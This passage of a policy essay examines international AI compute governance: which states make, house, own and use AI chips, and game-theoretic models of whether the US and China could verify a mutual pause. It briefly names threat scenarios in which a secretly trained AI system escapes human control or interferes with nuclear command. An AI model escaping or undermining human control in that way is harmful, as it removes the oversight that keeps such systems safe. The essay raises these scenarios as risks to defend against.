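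A fixed percentage also becomes less reassuring as the world's stock of chips grows. The 1.5% of chips that Plan A might fail to find would be 150,000 out of 10 million, but 1.5 million out of 100 million. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They would search for old chips even if new ones soon outnumbered them.

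The AI Futures Project has some reason to care more about proportions of compute. Its plan lets the declared projects keep advancing, and Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with them. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that a secret effort with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This could somewhat reassure a state that fears being overtaken by a rival, because the lawful projects would be far ahead and could help it respond.

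It is less reassuring if the main danger is an AI system that escapes human control. A secret project could build such a system without overtaking anyone, and the size of the lawful projects may not limit the damage. A long freeze also improves the secret project's relative position, because the lawful projects stand still. In a reply to readers of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project accepted that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain one if the world had halted AI and dismantled the chip industry. An agreement with stricter limits on declared training can safely miss fewer chips, so it can rely less on inspecting only the largest holders.

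## How concentrated AI compute is, layer by layer

The claim that a few states control AI compute can refer to making chips, housing them, owning them or using them, and each can give a different government some power over the same chip. For example, a chip made in Taiwan might sit in a Malaysian data centre owned by an American cloud company, which rents the chip to a developer in Singapore. Taiwan could have refused to export the chip, Malaysia can let inspectors into the building, the United States can give orders to the owner, and Singapore can regulate the developer. Compute is highly concentrated on all four measures, but most of the states that make the chips hold few of them.

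### Who can make AI chips

ASML's most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, though it is investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC is less dominant in chipmaking as a whole. Among companies that only manufacture other firms' designs, including chips for phones and PCs, it took 75% of third-quarter revenue, according to Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026).

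An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. SK Hynix has roughly 60% of the market and Samsung about 22%, according to *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an anonymous web page and so a weak source. TSMC then packages the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with short, dense wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

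| Step | Companies | Home state | Share of supply for leading AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | All |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Nearly all |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (two), United States | Most, between the three |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Nearly all |
| Design | Nvidia, followed by Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | United States, except Huawei (China) | Nvidia alone has over 66% of computing power in use |

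Some of these steps would be better places to limit AI than others. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers took over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers, the silicon discs that hold the processors' circuits. Most of the other wafers went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so a cap on wafers would hurt many industries outside AI, while a cap on HBM or advanced packaging would mostly affect AI. A cap on HBM or packaging would also be harder to get around. A chip designer that wants more wafers can outbid a phone company, but one that wants more HBM usually has to wait for a new production line, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. These estimates are based on the four designers' chip sales, so they leave out Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain.

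A refusal to supply would also take effect faster at some steps than at others. If the Netherlands stopped selling EUV machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has, but if South Korea stopped shipping memory, AI chip production would fall as soon as stocks ran out.

The United States can block some sales by other countries' companies, which may reduce the number of governments that have to agree on each decision. Samsung, a South Korean company, shipped an estimated seven million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New American export controls then effectively closed that market. But the shipments also suggest that South Korea would have let the trade continue without the American controls.

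The table also leaves out materials and lesser-known machines. According to the same anonymous page, Japan supplies about 55% of silicon wafers and 70% of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths they need, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). China could therefore retaliate if an agreement used the supply chain against it.

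A company may also make its products outside its home state. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records where each country has a position. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. The same pattern appears in chipmaking machines. In 2025, China's direct imports of these machines from the United States fell by more than a third to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia $3.4 billion (KrASIA, *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*). American companies still remained a vital source of advanced tools. An agreement to restrict these machines would have to specify whether it binds the company's home state, the state that ships the machine, or both.

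### Where the chips are

The best estimate of where AI compute is located comes from trade records. *Geopolitics of AI*, an October 2026 analysis of AI chip imports by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

The method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so they leave a customs record when they go abroad. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan, says the gap between the United States and China is widening, with the United States acquiring 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on slower chips. The average chip in China does about half as much work as the average chip elsewhere,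 so inspectors would have to check almost twice as many chips there for each unit of compute.

Customs records are least reliable when goods cross several borders. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a discrepancy that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Shipment records also do not show whether the chips are running. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports to the mainland. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but computes about as fast, so this stockpile could perform about 20 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Hong Kong belongs to China but has its own customs service, so an agreement would need a rule for whose chips these are while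 they are in storage.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted known computing clusters and found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China had 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such figures for China are a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its infrastructure. Cluster counts are also likely to miss small sites in every country, which may be why they show less compute outside the United States and China than the import data do.

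The states ranked below China have much smaller shares. Germany, Japan and France once led in high-performance computing, but Epoch AI now describes their role in AI clusters as marginal. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's bulletin that draws on the same data, puts the European Union's share at less than 5% and the combined share of all remaining countries at about 5%. On those figures, no state ranked below China could have more than about a third of China's share.

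AI compute is concentrated in a few states but spread across many data centres. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026), just over 60 very large data centres that were operating or under construction in July 2026 had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. Only three of the top 60 were in China. This was about 27% of the world's AI compute, so inspecting all of these sites would still miss most of it. Each visit would cover a lot of compute, though, because the sites average around 200,000 H100-equivalents.

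### Who owns them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had around a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also covers SpaceX's AI division and, as a separate category, Chinese customers, who owned just over 5%.

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips the largest designers have sold, using their revenue, prices and public statements. It then assigns those chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. Its *AI Chip Sales* gives most of the sales estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the ownership estimates add further uncertainty. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of compute in a category called "Other".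 Some data centres also have several owners, such as a tech company and outside investors.

Chinese companies own 5% of AI compute in the ownership figures, but 10% is in China according to the location data. The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips, which helps explain the gap. Buyers worldwide had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so 5% would be about 1 million and 10% about 2 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000, to the 1 million closes about two-thirds of the gap. The two datasets also cover different periods, so they need not match exactly.

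China's own statistics are closer to the lower number. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites data released at a Chinese industry conference that put the country's capacity at 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025, and a projection by the research firm IDC of 1,037 by the end of that year. An exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s at peak speed, so the projection corresponds to about 1 million H100-equivalents. If a treaty began with each side declaring its chips, the two sides might immediately dispute whether China had declared only half of its compute.

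The 71% that five companies own and the 72% that is in the United States are similar only by coincidence. Other American companies also own chips, and the big cloud companies often build abroad. The United States can therefore impose rules on a good deal of compute outside its borders by regulating its own companies, so fewer governments have to pass new laws. Inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter a Microsoft building abroad.

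### Who uses them

Many leading developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column of the table below compares their totals with the roughly 29,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% confidence interval | Runs of 10^26 FLOP it could do at once |
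|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 60 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 55 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 41 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 34 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 21 |

These developers could not use all of their chips for training without shutting down their products. OpenAI, for example, used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve its users.

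OpenAI's figure is one of the better supported because the company disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it rents, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this by assuming a mix of chip models with known power demands. Epoch could also use an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's power at 1.4 gigawatts. The estimates for Google and Meta are vaguer because both also use their chips for other work, such as recommending content and, in Google's case, renting them out.

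The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that they probably had access to less than half of the world's working AI compute. The rest may go to smaller developers, running freely available models, and systems for images, biology and robotics. An agreement that supervised only the leading developers would therefore leave out most of the hardware that others could use for a large training run.

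OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Renting can help an agreement, because the cloud provider is a second source of information about the developer. But a lease can also move a great deal of compute between users quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI. The deal gave a new user enough compute for ten runs of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors who track only hardware would have missed the change, because no chips moved.

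All five developers are American, and the estimates do not cover Chinese ones. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. If one of them trained a model on rented chips in a Malaysian data centre, location data would list the compute under Malaysia, and ownership data would list it under the chips' owner. An agreement limiting Chinese AI development would miss this training unless it also required cloud companies to report their foreign customers.

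### Less than two equal states

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the participants' squared shares. It runs from nearly 0, when there are many tiny participants, to 1, when one has everything. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized participants that would give the same index value.

Epoch AI's location shares happen to match those of states A and B in the earlier example with ten states. If eight other states divide the remaining 18% equally, as in that example, the index is

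0.72² + 0.10² + 8 × 0.0225² ≈ 0.53,

and 1 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 1.9. AI compute is therefore about as concentrated as if 1.9 equal-sized states had all of it. The unknown distribution of the 18% hardly matters. If one state had the whole remainder, the index would rise to 0.56, equivalent to 1.8 states. For comparison, the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 0.18.

The figure of 1.9 reflects one very large holder, the United States, and many much smaller ones, including China. The American share alone contributes 97% of the index. Without the United States, China would have 36% of the remaining compute, and the index would fall to about 0.18, equivalent to between five and six equal states. The case for starting with two states therefore depends less on China's share of compute than on its ability to develop advanced AI and on whether the United States would accept limits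 without China.

### How much the remaining 18% could do

The index is a poor guide to whether the other states could break an agreement, because it ignores the total amount of compute. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 18% is 3.6 million. Since a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29,000 for 100 days,

3,600,000 ÷ 29,000 ≈ 124,

so the chips outside the United States and China could perform about 124 such runs at the same time.

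Some of these chips were not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 million and 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, which reduces the result to between 74 and 99 runs. If the remainder is only 10%, as the cluster data suggest, it would still be enough for 41 to 55 runs. The number has probably grown since. Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents by July 2026, though they include some unfinished sites. 18% of that would be about 8 million, enough for around 275 runs.

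For one run of this size, a single state would need only 0.15% of the 20 million, or 0.07% of the 44 million.

These calculations exaggerate what the other states could easily do. Their chips are spread across many places and are often in use for other work. A government would have to seize or rent them, connect them and find people who could train a model. American companies own some of the chips and might refuse to help. But a site with 29,000 H100-equivalents would not be large by current standards. The biggest AI data centre had 80,000 in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months since then.

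The remainder looks much less threatening if the worry is that another state will overtake the leaders. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost 9% of all those sold. The European Union had fewer than 1 million, less than 5%, so it would have struggled to match Anthropic even with every chip devoted to one project. At current shares, probably only the United States and China can compete at the frontier on their own, while many more states could exceed a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP. This evidence therefore supports Premise 2 well for an agreement to manage a race, but less well for one that must prevent every run above a low threshold.

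### Which states an agreement would need

| Aim | States it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the supply of new chips | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the United States and probably Japan | They control the steps that are hardest to replace |
| Inspect most existing chips | United States and China | About 82% of compute is on their territory |
| Impose rules on most owners | United States, then China | Five American companies own 71%; Chinese companies own just over 5% |
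| Supervise the leading developers | United States and China, plus states where they rent chips | Developers may train models outside their home state |
| Rule out any run of 10^26 FLOP | Every state with about 29,000 H100-equivalents or more | A site of this size was about 0.15% of the world's compute in 2025 |

Making a chip requires every step, so a supplier whose step nobody else can perform can stop production without the others' help. Taiwan could also count nearly all new chips on its own, since they pass through its packaging plants. However, the supplier states would give up sales to enforce an agreement that mainly restrains other countries, and they might expect compensation or a say in the rules.

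Only the United States appears in every row, so every version of the agreement needs it. China could refuse inspection of its existing chips, but it has much less power over the supply of new ones. Taiwan has great influence over new chips and little over those already abroad. It is also the hardest supplier to bring into a treaty, because China claims it as its territory and most governments do not formally recognise it as a state. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might therefore need a separate arrangement with TSMC, or with Taiwan's authorities under some other name, to count new chips at the factory.

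## Whether the few states that matter would accept deep verification of each other

About 82% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China, so an agreement that relies on concentration needs those two states to inspect each other closely. When asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Inspections could show whether China had paused. But inspectors would also see things unrelated to the agreement, some of which a rival could use in a war.

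### What the two states would have to open

The two states would have to declare their AI chips, let inspectors count them and show what the chips are doing. The inspectors might also want access to the laboratories, where researchers develop methods that inspectors couldn't discover by counting chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close 20 monitoring and enforcement tools are to being usable. The table lists some of those ratings alongside the simpler methods that other proposals rely on.

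| What the parties check | What exists | What needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Sales records, visits, satellite images | Finding chips that owners have hidden |
| Whether a site is doing heavy computing | Electricity meters, cloud companies' billing records | Telling AI training from other heavy computing |
| What kind of work the chips do | Software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy at cooperative sites | Tests against operators who disguise their work |
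| How many operations each chip has performed | Counters already built into the H100 | Counters the owner cannot alter |
| What researchers are doing | Company logs, code, messages and interviews | Protecting unrelated secrets |

Ansari finds that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. The H100's counters, for example, were designed for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure versions, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. These versions could still be vulnerable to tampering, as long as inspectors could detect it.

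Harack and colleagues describe one way to check workloads while protecting secrets. The parties would install special-purpose verification devices in each other's data centres. They would also build a separate data centre, which both had vetted, to analyse sensitive records without revealing their contents.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the two states need not wait for such equipment. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. Inspectors could read messages, work logs, code and records of compute use, question employees and examine the hardware. Most AI companies already record much of this, so the main technical step would be giving inspectors access. They could then check rules that cannot be checked by counting chips, such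 as a ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research on their own, but the inspections would also expose far more information than a chip count.

### Why inspections can reveal too much

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be better off agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) concludes that the main obstacle is what inspections would reveal to a rival besides whether the state is complying. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect.

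In their model, state B could build new weapons, and state A could respond by arming or attacking. A offers B better terms in return for restraint. If B cheats, its weapons programme succeeds within a given period with probability λ. If the programme has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. B has no reason to cheat in secret as long as

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − V) − k.

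S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which A can use to reward B. The term in square brackets is the probability that B loses this reward, either because A catches B cheating or because the finished weapons become visible. W is B's payoff from conflict once it has the weapons, V is its payoff if A punishes it, and k is the cost of building them. The factor δ discounts later payoffs. The minimum level of transparency τ rises with B's potential gain from cheating.

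Inspections raise τ, but they can also help A win a war. If they reveal too much, A will do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. There is therefore also a maximum level of openness that is safe for B, and a deal with inspections is possible only if

minimum transparency ≤ maximum safe openness.

If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

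Iraq is the starkest of their cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to examine that office, because it was also responsible for hiding weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

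The great powers faced a milder version of the problem between the world wars. They could agree to limit battleships because spies could easily count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could count from outside. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for inspections, but only after negotiators had narrowed them to protect other secrets.

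The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the settings, so we can't tell from their evidence how often the same problem has prevented arms control elsewhere. Other researchers put more weight on domestic opposition. Coe and Vaynman reply that this opposition often has the same cause, since a government that refuses intrusive inspections gives the other side's hawks a good reason to reject the deal.

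### Data centres with several kinds of user

How much an inspection exposes depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, which civilian firms may run. Building the weapon is quicker and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors checking the second ban would have to see much more of a country's defences.

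A large AI data centre is easy to spot from outside, like the production plant, but its interior may have more in common with the base. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that the same cluster may serve researchers, commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military. Inspectors checking whether a training run exceeded a limit might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. They could also learn from the answers how quickly the country could mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings support its armed forces.

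Suppose a data centre's operator declares that 20,000 of its H100s are doing military work and refuses to let inspectors near them. On the assumptions used earlier, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. Moving military work into separate buildings would make the other chips easier to inspect, but the parties would still have to limit the size of the exempt sites. A military reserve of 3,000 H100s would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which the parties might tolerate. But in about ten days it could exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues. Lower limits therefore make it harder to exempt military computing from inspection.

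Daley suggests that monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the inspected state check what the equipment collects and keeps. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a determined government. Even simple reports that a site has kept the rules could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments if an analyst combined them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. A state must also consider what its rival could later learn from stored data using better AI.

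These worries can reinforce each other, because a state that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. The acceptable level of doubt is a political judgement. When the superpowers negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

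A third party could inspect both sides and report only whether each was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the problem, but both sides would have to trust the inspectors to be impartial and to keep out spies, and Iraq's experience gives them reason to doubt this.

The two states would also have different things to protect, so equal inspection rights may not seem like an equal exchange to either government. China discloses little about its AI infrastructure, so Washington would probably learn more from inspections about where China's computing is than Beijing would learn about where America's is. But Chinese inspectors in American laboratories could see the methods behind some of the world's most capable models.

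### How long a mutual pause could last

Even if the two states accept inspections at first, they may need more of them later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause between a leader and a follower, each of which could secretly resume development. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning it picks up methods from the leader. At first, diffusion accounts for 81% of its progress.

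If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down. When the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap G each month, it catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ months.

A follower that at first gets about four times as much progress from diffusion as from its own research needs roughly 12 months to close a six-month lead. In Gan's main version, research also speeds up as compute grows and models improve, and the values are chosen to give the same 12 months.

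Under the agreement, both states stop making their models more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times the compute gives twice the research capacity. A follower that cheats later in the pause can therefore catch up faster, even though the gap between the two states' models has not changed. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The catch-up time is the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

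Each government then compares four outcomes:

| Outcome for a state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs come from assumed values for survival, strategic control and the cost of development, and from an assumed chance of catastrophe of 10% if both states pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each state values survival at 1 and full control at 4. If both advance, each expects half the control, so its payoff is 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0, where 0.6 is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and 0.8 is the cost of development.

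The parties choose a level of monitoring m, the rate per month at which it would expose a cheater. If the response window is w months, the probability of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A state that is caught ends up in a race and gets 1.0, while one that is not caught gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay as long as

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, which means m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w.

But monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from a pause compared with a race. So m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.9 months. In Gan's example, the window falls below that length after month 18.9.

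| Case | Window at the start (months) | Window needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | 13.79 | Never starts |
| A state needs two months to restart | 10.0 | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 12.0 | 5.44 | 25.5 |
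| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never starts |

The pause in the example is due to end after 36 months. From month 31.8, a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart, so the model stops applying. The agreement would not necessarily collapse at that point. Plan A's pause is about five years long.

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and took several other values from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Changing these assumptions can change the results greatly. One variant uses the scenario's own risks, including an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous. Cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In another, a race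 carries a 28% risk, so the states gain less from avoiding it, and cooperation ends at month 0.1.

The direction of the main result is more dependable than the dates, but it also depends on certain conditions. The window shrinks because compute keeps growing, so in Gan's model it would stop shrinking if an agreement also stopped the installation of new chips. The model also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader, even though in the main example the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first after restarting on schedule. Even when cooperation is possible, both states may race if each expects the other to.

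Deterrence in the model also leaves a large risk. At the lowest level of monitoring that removes the incentive to cheat, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheating follower in time. A government that fears a single secret project might insist on a 90% chance. At the start of the pause, that would require m = ln(10) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.19, and each state would lose 27 × 0.19 ≈ 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

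Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the danger of exposing secrets. Coe and Vaynman count that danger and leave out the inspection budget, which they regard as usually negligible. For AI, exposure may well be the larger problem. If exposure increases with monitoring, the two problems reinforce each other. The monitoring needed to deter the follower rises by about 70% between the start of the pause and month 18, so each state would have to reveal more to keep the same agreement going.

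### Fewer parties, but closer rivals

Concentration is appealing partly because two states can negotiate more easily than 190. But the few states that matter may be close competitors, and Gan's model suggests that close competitors are harder to reassure. In the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would allow an agreement to begin, but the model implies it would last only about five months.

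If the two states are equal in capability too, either can take the lead as soon as it cheats. Whether an agreement can work then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it can never begin if six months are enough.

China now has only about a seventh as much compute as the United States. Suppose both put the same share of their chips into one project, and the follower learns nothing from the leader. Under Gan's formula, an agreement could then begin only with a lead of about three and a half months, compared with 11.6 months if the two had equal compute. If the follower did learn from the leader, the necessary lead would be longer. America's large share of compute could therefore give it more time to respond to cheating, and so make an agreement easier to monitor.

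A large advantage can also make the two sides less willing to cooperate. If the leader expects a race to give it 60% of the control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from a pause and more to gain from cheating. Cooperation in the main example then ends at month 2.9. Daley adds that a leader expecting a durable advantage has little reason to accept even a system that only warns its rival of large training runs. Conditions for an agreement may be best when the lead is big enough to leave time for a response but not so big that either side prefers to race.

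### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are talking about AI, but the commitments they have announced involve little verification. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to begin a new round of talks. China presented this as a formal result, while the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. By late September they had held their first AI dialogue, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, although President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails.

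After a summit in Washington that month, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

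Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would need to see how the other side's armed forces make decisions. At about the same time, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

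By early December, the reported commitments covered warnings, testing methods and a principle for military decisions. None would require either state to declare its chips, admit inspectors or let the other check a training run.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, published a paper on verification. It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the parties can check. An example of a checkable claim is "this site has not performed a training run above 10^26 FLOP", as opposed to "we develop AI responsibly". The paper describes three approaches, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. It does not commit either government to anything, and it concludes that finding arrangements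 both countries could accept will require work with public authorities and industry.

### Modest exchanges or inspectors in the laboratories

An incident channel could be useful in a crisis. American and Chinese security experts have warned that an AI system that interferes with nuclear command could leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival has attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A quick message could prevent a disastrous mistake without either side having to open its data centres to inspection. Daley considers mutual warnings a more plausible bargain than limits on AI, because both sides can keep developing AI.

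But exchanges of information can raise the same suspicions as inspections. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue the talks serve US interests by offering insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing could take that as a reason to share less. A warning system also depends on honest reports, and a government with a secret training project has no reason to report it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, therefore argues for combining shared warning signs with brakes that the parties can enforce without trusting each other.

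Choussat and Khoja think the two states could go straight to whole-lab inspection if they were frightened enough. Mass unemployment, terrorist attacks or an out-of-control AI system could harm both countries, whichever one built the AI. They also think the companies would lose few secrets through inspections, because employees change jobs and foreign spies can already steal a great deal. Inspectors would use the chip suppliers' sales records to look for hidden projects.

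The point about secrets is less convincing for military work than for commercial work. An AI company may already assume that rivals will learn its methods, but a government would still not want a potential enemy to know which data centres its armed forces depend on. Spies also don't see everything now, and whole-lab inspection could spread methods faster. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion gives the leader almost three more months before the follower catches up. Inspections that increased diffusion would shorten the leader's advantage and so increase the need for monitoring.

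Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors have counted warheads on each other's military bases. But their proposal would give inspectors much broader access than a warhead count requires, letting them read almost everything a company's researchers write. Monitoring the chip supply chain may also miss some hidden projects, because smugglers have already taken hundreds of thousands of chips into China.

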